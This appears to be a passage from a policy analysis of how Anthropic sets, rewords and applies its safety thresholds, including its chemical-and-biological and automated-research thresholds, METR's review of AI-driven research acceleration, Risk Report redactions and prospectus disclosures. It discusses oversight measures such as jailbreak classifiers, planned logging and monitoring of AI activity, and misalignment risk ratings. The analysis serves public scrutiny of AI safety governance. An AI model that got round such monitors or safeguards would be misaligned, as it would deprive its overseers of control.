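A later model, Claude Opus 5, shows why the objection matters. Anthropic again concluded that the model met CB-1 but not CB-2, and gave it the same protections as the older Opus 4.8. It explained that the model's chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5. That comparison can't justify lighter protections by itself, because the public version of Mythos 5 had the extra classifiers. Anthropic may have had good evidence that Opus 5 was well below Mythos 5 in biology. But a reader who knew only that Anthropic had judged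 a model below CB-2 could not have predicted which protections it would get.

Outsiders can test some of the protections by asking Fable 5 biology questions and seeing when another model takes over, but they can't check whether the classifiers run everywhere they should. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's biological classifiers had not covered 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The public learned of this gap from Anthropic's Risk Report in August.

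### Redrawing the threshold

Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in version 3.3 of the policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026. The table compares the wording in version 3.0 with that in version 3.4, which kept the change.

| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "significantly help threat actors" make or obtain such weapons and use them | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier |
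| Who uses it | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "a well-resourced team", for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| How bad the weapon could be | Damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | Consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" |
| What the comparison is with | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

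To meet the threshold, a model now has to replace a leading specialist, where before it only had to help a team significantly, so fewer models will qualify on that count. But the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19, so the threshold covers more weapons.

The difference matters for Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that the model could probably speed up expert teams working on a novel weapon and "materially increase their chances of success". That sounds a lot like significant help to an expert-backed team, which was the February test. Anthropic put the model below CB-2 largely because it could not replace most world-class experts, a reason that would have mattered much less under the old wording. Still, the old wording might not have covered Mythos 5 either. Anthropic would also have had to decide whether the weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19, which it did not do in the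 system card.

There is good reason to prefer the new version, because "significantly help" is vague enough that a very good search engine might qualify. It is more definite, though still hard to answer, whether a team would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted the replacement of experts as a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering no others. For example, a model might let ordinary scientists try so many approaches so quickly that they succeed without expert judgement.

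The timing invites suspicion, since Anthropic released Mythos 5 only weeks after changing the threshold. The only reason Anthropic gives in its change log is that the new wording better tracks "the threat model of concern". It doesn't record which test results it had at the time or name a model that the old wording would have classified wrongly. Anthropic gave a much fuller explanation in July when it reworded the automated-research threshold.

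The two officers who make the determinations also propose changes to the threshold, subject to the board's approval. Anthropic must publish a new version of the policy by the day it takes effect and record the differences, so anyone can see what changed. But it can publish on that day, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand. Outsiders also can't tell whether a test result prompted the change. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by stating its finding under both the old and new wording for the first major model after a revision.

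### Giving thresholds less weight

Under version 2.2, a finding led to a particular set of protections. Version 3.0 still ties some protections to thresholds, as GovAI notes, but the main product of the new process is a Risk Report, in which Anthropic weighs the remaining risk against the benefits. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the first model assessed under version 3.0, Claude Mythos Preview, says the new process emphasizes binary findings less and overall risk more.

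Overall risk is closer to what people care about. A powerful model behind strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a slightly weaker one with hardly any, but a list of crossed thresholds would rank it as more dangerous. However, "low" risk is even harder to define than a "crossed" threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", while maintaining that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium". He pointed out that these terms have no strict definition, and that Anthropic had also changed one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low" after the fact. People who disagree about CB-2 can at least argue about whether a model replaces a specialist, but it is much less clear what evidence would settle a disagreement between "low" and "medium".

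Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem in version 3.0. It wrote that a structure based on arguments allows flexibility, but that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties, probably governments in the end, decide which companies' arguments are adequate.

For now, the same two officers approve each Risk Report. When a new model comes out between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how it affects the last assessment. Outsiders can read the reasoning, and Anthropic must disclose every redaction. At least 200 employees see the unredacted text and can raise concerns, including anonymously. About once a year, Anthropic must also commission an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, though the review doesn't cover whether its conclusions were right.

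A full external review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so its own finding helps determine whether a review is required.

Voluntary reviews can draw on more than the public text. For its review of the February report, METR saw five redacted passages and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. The public has also learned things from Risk Reports that it would not have learned from a bare threshold finding. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic had disclosed some alarming information that it could have withheld.

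### Serious but not literal

In his commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz wrote that he takes such policies seriously but no longer takes them literally, "in either direction". He expects Anthropic and other leading AI companies to change a threshold, or find some other way to ignore it, if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it stays technically below but is obviously dangerous in the way the rule was meant to catch.

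Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5 fits the second prediction fairly well, since the company added protections while denying that the model had crossed the threshold. The rewording of CB-2 looks more like the first, but only if Anthropic made the change because it expected a model to cross the threshold and considered that harmless. Nobody outside the company has shown that this was the reason.

Mowshowitz would still like companies to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count. These policies were originally based on if-then commitments, in which a company decides in advance what it will do if a certain thing happens. A company that keeps such a commitment only when it still agrees with it is just using its current judgement. That judgement is likely to be at its worst near a release, when the company wants to ship the model and is more easily convinced that the rule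 doesn't apply. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic should set an example for other companies.

A company that honours a threshold this way will sometimes delay a harmless model or pay for protections it doesn't need. Mowshowitz accepts this, within limits. He wants companies to be able to relax their rules, because otherwise none would dare to write strict ones, but he thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher than it is, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions so far about what to release and when.

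Given that last judgement, his case doesn't rely on a disaster. A company can use its discretion well for years and outsiders still won't know what it will do next time. They would probably be happy if it departed from its rules only to be more careful, but the same two officers can use the same kind of judgement to be less careful.

### The replies from Anthropic

Anthropic's main reply is that the thresholds turned out to be much blurrier than it expected. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its announcement of the February rewrite, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model has clearly approached a threshold but tests can't show whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic had applied the safeguards in such cases as a precaution. But it had also hoped that thresholds would help persuade governments and other companies to act together, and an uncertain result was a weak argument for doing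 so.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, gave a fuller defence in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He wrote that in the old policy Anthropic tried to use one list of thresholds to recommend what would keep the whole world safe, assess the risk of its own models, and push itself to improve its protections. Version 3.0 splits these jobs between a set of industry recommendations, Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, respectively.

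Karnofsky thinks the old approach worked when the goal was difficult but achievable. He credits it with Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks for biological weapons, which needed help from many teams with other priorities. But he thought the next level would probably have required protection against state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that without pausing development or slowing it drastically. So the policy no longer gave staff a useful plan.

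He also opposed a pause by Anthropic alone. He argued that other companies would carry on, and that the public would not see the pause as a warning if Anthropic couldn't show that the danger was real. He gave the ASL-3 decision as an example. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Karnofsky regards a rigid commitment as a bet that its author has predicted the future correctly. If the prediction is wrong, staff may spend their time complying with a rule that no longer reduces risk instead of doing work that would. He wants it to be hard to change a good policy for a bad reason, but doesn't think every change should count against a company.

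This answers the demand for permanent rules better than it answers Mowshowitz, who also wants rules to change when there is good evidence. He and Karnofsky partly agree about timing. Karnofsky preferred to revise the policy early because a last-minute change would send a worse signal to other companies. By that reasoning, the rewrite of CB-2 a few weeks before Mythos 5 is harder to defend than version 3.0.

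Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the new policy ensures that a Risk Report or a roadmap will be good. He relies on outsiders to compare what different companies publish, and on companies wanting to avoid embarrassment. That could work well for published arguments, but less well for evidence that a company keeps to itself.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's record in October 2026 in a long reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Calvin had made nine complaints. One was that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Another was that it had created a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on models it uses internally. Amodei said both changes were necessary for flexibility, but accepted that the company could have handled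 some of the other matters Calvin raised better.

Amodei's larger argument was that Anthropic does more good by being at the front of the industry and showing that it is possible to build AI responsibly, a strategy he calls a "race to the top". He listed precautions and political positions that had cost the company money:

- It supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.
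- It put very strong biological safeguards on its models. Amodei said it had seen concerning results in trials and had blocked possible attempts to misuse the models for weapons.
- It delayed the release of Mythos.
- It supported export controls and refused to sell to companies based in China.

Mowshowitz agreed that the items on Amodei's full list had been expensive, though he thought other legitimate considerations had left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The list is decent evidence that the company will give up revenue for safety. It is weaker evidence that the company will keep to its thresholds, because Anthropic chose each of these sacrifices at the time. Calvin's complaint was about sacrifices that the company had promised in advance and later stopped promising.

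### The dispute over motive

Some people suspect that Anthropic calls its models dangerous to advertise how powerful they are, while others suspect that it avoids calling them dangerous to save money and time.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, came close to the first view in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was attacking the company's warnings and its influence on state laws, not its safety levels. But the same suspicion can extend to a safety-level designation, since warning customers that a model might help someone make a weapon also implies that it is very good at biology.

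Anthropic does mention danger in its marketing. On the product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it reports the model's test scores and also explains that people could misuse its abilities to create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. This warning could be a boast, but the risk of misuse is also why the public gets a restricted version, so Anthropic would have to tell customers something like this even if it didn't want to impress them.

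The CB-2 decision is better evidence against the advertising theory. Anthropic had a model near its more alarming weapons threshold and was adding protections anyway. With little extra burden, it could have announced the first AI able to stand in for a world-class weapons specialist, but it said the model fell short. Karnofsky also said the company lacked compelling evidence of high risk, which would be an odd admission if the aim were advertising.

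The second suspicion predates all of these decisions. In a 2024 LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one commenter wrote that the chief executive is "hugely incentivized" to release models, because holding one back might endanger the company. Another replied that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer only approve or reject a report arguing that a model is below a threshold. This describes the procedure fairly, but the incentive remains because the same company writes and approves the report.

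Karnofsky has confirmed that the incentive was real. He wrote that under the old policy he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because crossing one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down. He didn't think the company had made any unreasonable decisions as a result. His account is good evidence of the pressure, since he worked on the policy and had little to gain by admitting this, but it doesn't show that the pressure changed a finding.

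He expects version 3.0 to make honest findings easier by making them less burdensome. This is plausible, but it also means that a finding now has less effect. For CB-2, most of the remaining burden would have been the embarrassment of falling short of the industry standard.

The launch of Fable 5 gives mixed evidence about haste. Anthropic said it had made the new classifiers broad and robust so that it could release the model sooner, and planned to make them more precise later. It was in a hurry, but it saved time by blocking too many of its customers' legitimate questions. If it had only wanted to save money, it could have cited its CB-2 finding as a reason to leave the classifiers out.

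Anthropic's record fits the second suspicion in one respect. It treated CBRN-3 as possibly crossed when it had the matching protections ready, and it ruled out CBRN-4 when a different answer would probably have kept Claude Opus 4 off the market. But an honest company could easily have reached the same findings, because CBRN-4 describes a much harder feat. A better test of motive would be a model with strong evidence that it had crossed a threshold, at a time when that finding would have serious consequences for Anthropic. The evidence on Mythos 5 was nearly that strong, but by then Anthropic had made the consequences of such a finding minor.

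Motives can also be mixed. Anthropic added another classifier to Fable 5 that blocks help with building frontier AI models, though no capability threshold requires it. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, but its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on LessWrong, says the classifier may be more about competition than safety and considers that legitimate too. It is more critical of Anthropic's original plan to alter some of these requests without telling the user. Anthropic dropped that plan within 48 hours of a strong public reaction, which was possible only because it had described the plan in the system card.

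## The automated-research threshold, withheld in August and declared in November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns AI that speeds up the development of better AI, which would leave people less time to notice a danger and respond. In August 2026 the company judged that it had not crossed this threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, although it did not think its newest model had reached it. By then its policy no longer required it to treat the threshold as crossed when it was unsure, so Anthropic had to decide for itself how to handle its doubts.

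### What counts as a doubling

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July, gives two ways to meet the threshold, both of which Zinner describes in detail. Anthropic meets it if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, meaning "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline pace.

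The doubling test covers a case METR raised in May, in which AI greatly speeds up research without replacing the researchers. Anthropic had included dramatic acceleration in the threshold since February, and last revised the wording five weeks before publishing the August Risk Report.

Anthropic bases the baseline on both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the acceleration must seem likely to grow if the trend continues.

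These conditions are meant to exclude ordinary growth. A company that doubled its staff and chips might also double its pace, but the speedup would end when the company stopped expanding. If AI caused the speedup, the better AI that resulted could cause another.

Anthropic notes in the policy that doubling the pace of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose staff spend four weeks of a ten-week project writing code and six waiting for a model to train. If AI lets them write the code twice as fast, the project takes eight weeks, which is only 1.25 times as fast. Even if the code took no time, the project would still take six weeks. To double the pace, AI would also have to help in other ways, such as choosing better experiments so that staff waste fewer training runs.

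People also mean different things by productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines a fourfold gain as AI being as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour without AI help. It considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models achieved this. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal emoji polls in October, when they estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

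### The public and private versions of the August report

Anthropic's Risk Report, published on 14 August, described the company's position as of 15 July. Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's production systems.

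Anthropic's progress had already sped up in 2025. The company was fairly confident that AI was not the cause, but it thought AI had since been a key factor in keeping up the faster pace. It still rated the risk from automated research as "low". ai.rud.is' commentary for cybersecurity professionals, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found "noticeably less conviction" behind this rating and noted that the company's best task-based tests had saturated.

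In the private version, which METR later read, Anthropic was less sure that the pace had not doubled. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate was a factor just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

The public statement was accurate as a best guess, but it left out how close the guess was to the threshold. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, or 1.97 years' worth of progress in one year. That is eleven days' worth of progress short of a doubling, a smaller difference than anyone can measure.

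### What METR found in November

On 5 November, METR published its review of this part of the Risk Report. It found the risk low and thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed. It also thought the public version understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold.

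The review accompanied a broader study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work.

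METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It compared the pace of progress since October 2025 with the pace over the previous 18 months.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8 |
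| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The main analysis alone does not settle the question. If one treats its range as a rough probability curve, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. The range accounts only for errors in the models' scores, not for the choice of models or the possibility that Anthropic had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later speedup look larger.

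METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

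An 80% share easily satisfies the condition that AI plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling. But if AI caused 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, Anthropic's pace without AI would have been about 1.18, and 1.9 is only 1.6 times that. Anthropic would therefore have been well short of a doubling if the policy is read strictly, as comparing the actual pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without AI. It would have been close to the threshold on a looser reading, in which the total pace must double and AI must explain much of the increase. People with the same data could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

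*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. After reading METR's report and Anthropic's policy, she concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the automated-research threshold already. She was writing in November, so she could be right even if the July models had not crossed it.

### Whether doubt should have counted in August

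By its own private account, Anthropic had neither ruled out nor confirmed in July that the threshold had been reached. Under version 2.2 of the policy, this would have required stronger protections, since 1.97 is not far below 2. The closest threshold in version 2.2, AI R&D-5, called for ASL-4 protections, which Anthropic had never specified.

Version 3.4 didn't require Anthropic to act on that doubt. The policy refers to plausibility only for AI's share of the speedup. For the threshold to be crossed, Anthropic has to observe or expect the doubling itself. People normally say they expect something if they think it more likely than not, and Anthropic thought the true figure was probably below 2. On that reading, it was entitled to report that it had not crossed the threshold.

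But the policy also covers expectations about the future. In July Anthropic's estimate was already just below 2, and it thought AI was helping to sustain the faster pace. If it also expected the acceleration to grow even slightly, it should have expected a doubling soon, and could have declared the threshold met in August on much the same grounds as in November. Because Anthropic hasn't published what it forecast in July, outsiders can't tell whether its expectations changed during the autumn or it became more willing to act on them.

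The answer also depends on how far ahead Anthropic is supposed to look. Someone who believes that AI will eventually automate research already expects a doubling at some point, while someone who looks only a month ahead won't expect one until it has almost happened. If the period isn't fixed, the company can meet the threshold earlier or later by choosing a longer or shorter one.

A finding that the July models had crossed the threshold could have made a full external review compulsory. METR reviewed this part of the report anyway, but only because Anthropic agreed.

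The delay probably did little direct harm, since METR also thought the risk was low. But for nearly twelve weeks, the public did not know that Anthropic considered a crossing plausible. Governments and other developers might have wanted to know this even if it changed nothing inside the company. Anthropic could have told them in one sentence, without publishing the confidential figures behind that view.

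The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar fault, because it too could result in a report that the threshold had not been crossed even when there was a substantial chance that it had. In August, though, Anthropic had recorded the doubt in the private version.

### Three versions of the prospectus

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes the company and its risks to investors. It then revised its description of the acceleration twice in fifteen days, as Zinner found by comparing the versions.

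- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that it had already failed to identify one in time in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it wrote that it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It specified that the decision did not rest on what it had observed from current models.

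With its change on 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had already missed an acceleration, which is a concrete reason to doubt that it would notice the next one in time. This admission is more useful than the lists of possible problems that companies often publish, because readers can't tell from those lists which problems are likely.

The last revision came five days after METR published its findings. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, so it must have seen the findings before they came out. The findings may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic had already warned, three days before METR published, that it might soon meet the threshold.

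A prospectus also gives a company different incentives from a safety policy. Investors can sue if a company leaves out an important risk, so Anthropic had a legal reason to mention a crossing it only thought possible. Version 3.4 gave it no similar reason to report a possible crossing as anything other than "not crossed". The warning would be just as accurate if Anthropic, which was about to sell shares, also wanted investors to know how fast its research was moving, as some people will suspect.

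People who follow AI safety could easily have missed the declaration. Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was still the August Risk Report.

### A model below a threshold that the company has met

The day before it filed the declaration, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic wrote in the card that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers and engineers. It did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

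Zinner points out that the system card and the filing can both be right, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go. Anthropic could expect its research to reach the threshold even if that model had not.

Anthropic applies the same threshold to a particular model's ability to replace the researchers and to the pace of progress. The pace depends on all the models the company uses, as well as on its staff, computers and methods, so testing Mythos 5.2 alone can't show whether it speeds up research enough to double the pace.

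Anthropic made this harder to follow on 10 November by removing this sentence from the prospectus: "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." According to the system card, the statement was still true of Anthropic's newest model, but someone who compared only the filings could take the deletion as a sign that a current model had crossed the threshold.

The finding on Mythos 5.2 also resembles the one in August, in that Anthropic was unsure and recorded the model as below the threshold. This time it described its doubt in the system card, so readers could better judge how much weight to give the finding.

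### The case for acting on expectation

Anthropic has a good argument for not waiting until a doubling shows up in the data. It acknowledged in the filing that much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators. A model's test scores reflect research that people did months earlier. By the time several models have good enough scores to establish a trend, the company may already be using their successors.

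The delay matters more as progress speeds up. If the evidence arrives four months late and the pace has doubled, Anthropic learns of the change only after eight months' worth of progress at the old rate. New protections also take time to build. Anthropic prepared its ASL-3 safeguards before it had finished testing Claude Opus 4, so they were ready for the release. Logging and security research that began only after a confirmed doubling would miss the period in which the doubling happened.

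Declaring the threshold too early does relatively little harm under the measures Anthropic plans. If the doubling never comes, the company will have spent money on better monitoring and security that would probably be useful anyway. The argument would be weaker if the declaration obliged Anthropic to stop training models, because a bad forecast could then be very expensive.

Acting on expectation still differs from the old "cannot rule out" standard. If Anthropic put the chance of a doubling at 30%, version 2.2 would have required it to act, but few people would say it expected a doubling. The new test is harder to meet in that respect but easier in another, since a forecast about models that don't yet exist can be enough.

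Anthropic also has to show that the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this question into three links. Better AI has to do much more research work, the extra work has to increase the total research effort, and the extra effort has to produce better AI. After reading METR's findings, he thought the first link was much stronger than he had believed. He was less sure about the second, because researchers might soon run short of computing power for experiments. They had roughly doubled their pace without hitting that limit, but they could still hit it later.

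Davidson was mainly interested in whether progress would keep accelerating after AI had automated all the research, which goes further than Anthropic's condition. His reasoning supports expecting AI to speed up research further in the near term. It gives less support to indefinite acceleration, but Anthropic doesn't need to believe in that to declare the threshold met.

### Checking a forecast that nobody has published

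Outsiders can't currently check the forecasts behind the declaration. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not identify the future models it had in mind, or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR said that redactions prevented it from sharing some material, including forecasts of how future models would score.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions extended to METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

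This concern is reasonable, because a company shouldn't publish instructions for speeding up AI progress if that progress is dangerously fast. Sam McCandlish, who as Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the two people who make determinations, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa quotes him as writing that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

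METR saw much more than the public did. Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, forecasts of a future model's results, and access to staff who could explain them. But METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Others have tried to check the acceleration using public information. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of the capabilities index using different groups of models. The data fitted quite well with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. That would be a substantial acceleration, but not a doubling. METR's evidence counts against a jump with no lasting change in pace, but dprkay's version includes both a jump and a lasting change.

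Mowshowitz thinks that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump and no change in the underlying pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. METR could include those models because Anthropic shared their scores. An outsider who relied on product launches would learn about the acceleration late and might misjudge its size.

Anthropic could let outsiders check the declaration by giving METR a dated forecast of its models' scores to publish after the models came out. Competitors would learn little from old predictions, and the public could see whether Anthropic's forecasts were accurate. This would not prove that the declaration was justified in November, since a sensible forecast can turn out wrong, but over several rounds it would show whether the company tends to overestimate or underestimate its models.

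Mowshowitz prefers a more forceful remedy. He praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, but thinks Congress should see METR's full report and supported a call for Congress to subpoena the company. Legislators could then examine the evidence without giving it to competitors. They would still need expert help to interpret it, since even METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure what much of it meant.

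### What the declaration changed

In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold, and it promised further reports. The policy already describes what the company plans to do once the threshold is met.

The most distinctive plan is for a state of "eyes on everything", in which Anthropic would record critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats, including worrying behaviour by AI systems as well as by staff. The plan addresses Anthropic's warning in the prospectus that it "may lose visibility" into some of its processes as AI does more of the work.

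Anthropic also planned to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached a similar goal for its chemical and biological safeguards on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule. It had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared its results with those of outside participants. That work began long before the declaration, so it wasn't a result of the declaration.

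The November declaration did not oblige Anthropic to slow down, because the company had dropped its original promise to pause and does not commit to following, on its own, the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Holden Karnofsky had predicted that lighter consequences would make it easier for the company to admit crossing a threshold, and the declaration fits that prediction.

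It is unclear whether the declaration makes an external review compulsory. The review requirement applies to a Risk Report that covers a model past this threshold, and Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming a model. If it continues to find that each existing model falls short, it could argue that the requirement doesn't apply. However, the policy does say that Risk Reports on Anthropic's progress at this threshold are subject to external review. The next report, due by February 2027, should show how Anthropic interprets these provisions.

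Some critics were more concerned about the race to build such AI than about the wording of the threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy shortly before its share sale. It also reported that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, had criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. Better monitoring inside Anthropic would not answer that objection, because these critics want the research itself to stop.

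Anthropic took a more drastic step later in the month. On 30 November, Amodei wrote in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

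The pause addresses a similar worry to the threshold, but it isn't one of the measures the policy lists for automated research. It also affects people outside Anthropic, while the acceleration comes from models that Anthropic's own staff use, including some never released to the public. Holding back a release gives the company more time to protect customers and the public from misuse, but doesn't by itself slow research inside Anthropic.

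## Whether a precautionary designation can be withdrawn

When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 its ASL-3 protections as a precaution in May 2025, it allowed for withdrawing them later. It said in the announcement that it would keep evaluating the model's ability to help with weapons. If it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, it wrote, "then we may remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections". In the longer report published with the announcement, Anthropic said it might return the model to ASL-2. It also warned that working out a model's status takes longer as models get closer to a threshold.

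Anthropic does not appear to have published a conclusion about Claude Opus 4's status, or any results from its further evaluation of the model. Its public log of safety policy changes and some related decisions includes the February 2026 finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the junior-researcher threshold. Up to 26 May 2026, the log has no entry that settles the status of Claude Opus 4. The February 2026 Risk Report does not settle it either.

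Anthropic did not break a promise by keeping the protections in place, because it had said only that it might remove them. It did say without qualification that it would keep evaluating the model, but outsiders can't tell how much evaluation it did.

### What a withdrawal would have taken

To withdraw the ASL-3 designation from Claude Opus 4 under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would have needed a finding about the model, someone with the authority to accept that finding, and a way to tell the public.

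The announcement and the policy set different conditions for the finding. The announcement required only that the model had not crossed the threshold, while the policy lets Anthropic keep a model at ASL-2 only if it is sufficiently far below the threshold. A model just below the threshold would meet only the first condition. If the policy takes precedence, as it presumably does, Anthropic would have had to produce the same evidence whose absence had led it to apply ASL-3. The planning trial would have needed many times more participants to provide that evidence.

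Waiting doesn't make it easier to get the evidence needed to withdraw a designation. CBRN-3 compares a model's help with the online resources of 2023, so the spread of good free AI since then doesn't make a model count as less helpful. Even the large laboratory trial, in which AI helped novices little, compared AI with the internet of 2025 rather than 2023. Anthropic must also allow for the better prompts and tools that outsiders might add, which keep improving after a model's release.

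Version 2.2 has no separate procedure for lowering a model's protections. The closest route would be for Anthropic to argue in a new Capability Report that the model is far below the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could then accept the report. It is unclear whether their duty to inform the board and the Trust before a deployment applies to a model already on sale.

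The rules on public notice have a similar gap. Anthropic promised to publish a summary of its findings when it deploys a model, and to notify the US government if a model needs more than ASL-2. It did not promise to do either when a model no longer needs more than ASL-2.

The two officers also had to re-approve the ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. That review was meant to confirm whether the safeguards were suitable and working, not whether the model still needed them. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 in February 2026, before a full year had passed.

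Version 2.2 describes one way to lower protections that does not depend on the model's abilities. If another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, since its models would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

### What the 2026 policy and California law add

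Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has included a commitment to maintain "equally or more robust measures over time" for models that reach CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, although details may change. This commitment covers models that have the ability CB-1 describes, so it would not stop Anthropic from removing the protections if the company found that a model lacked that ability.

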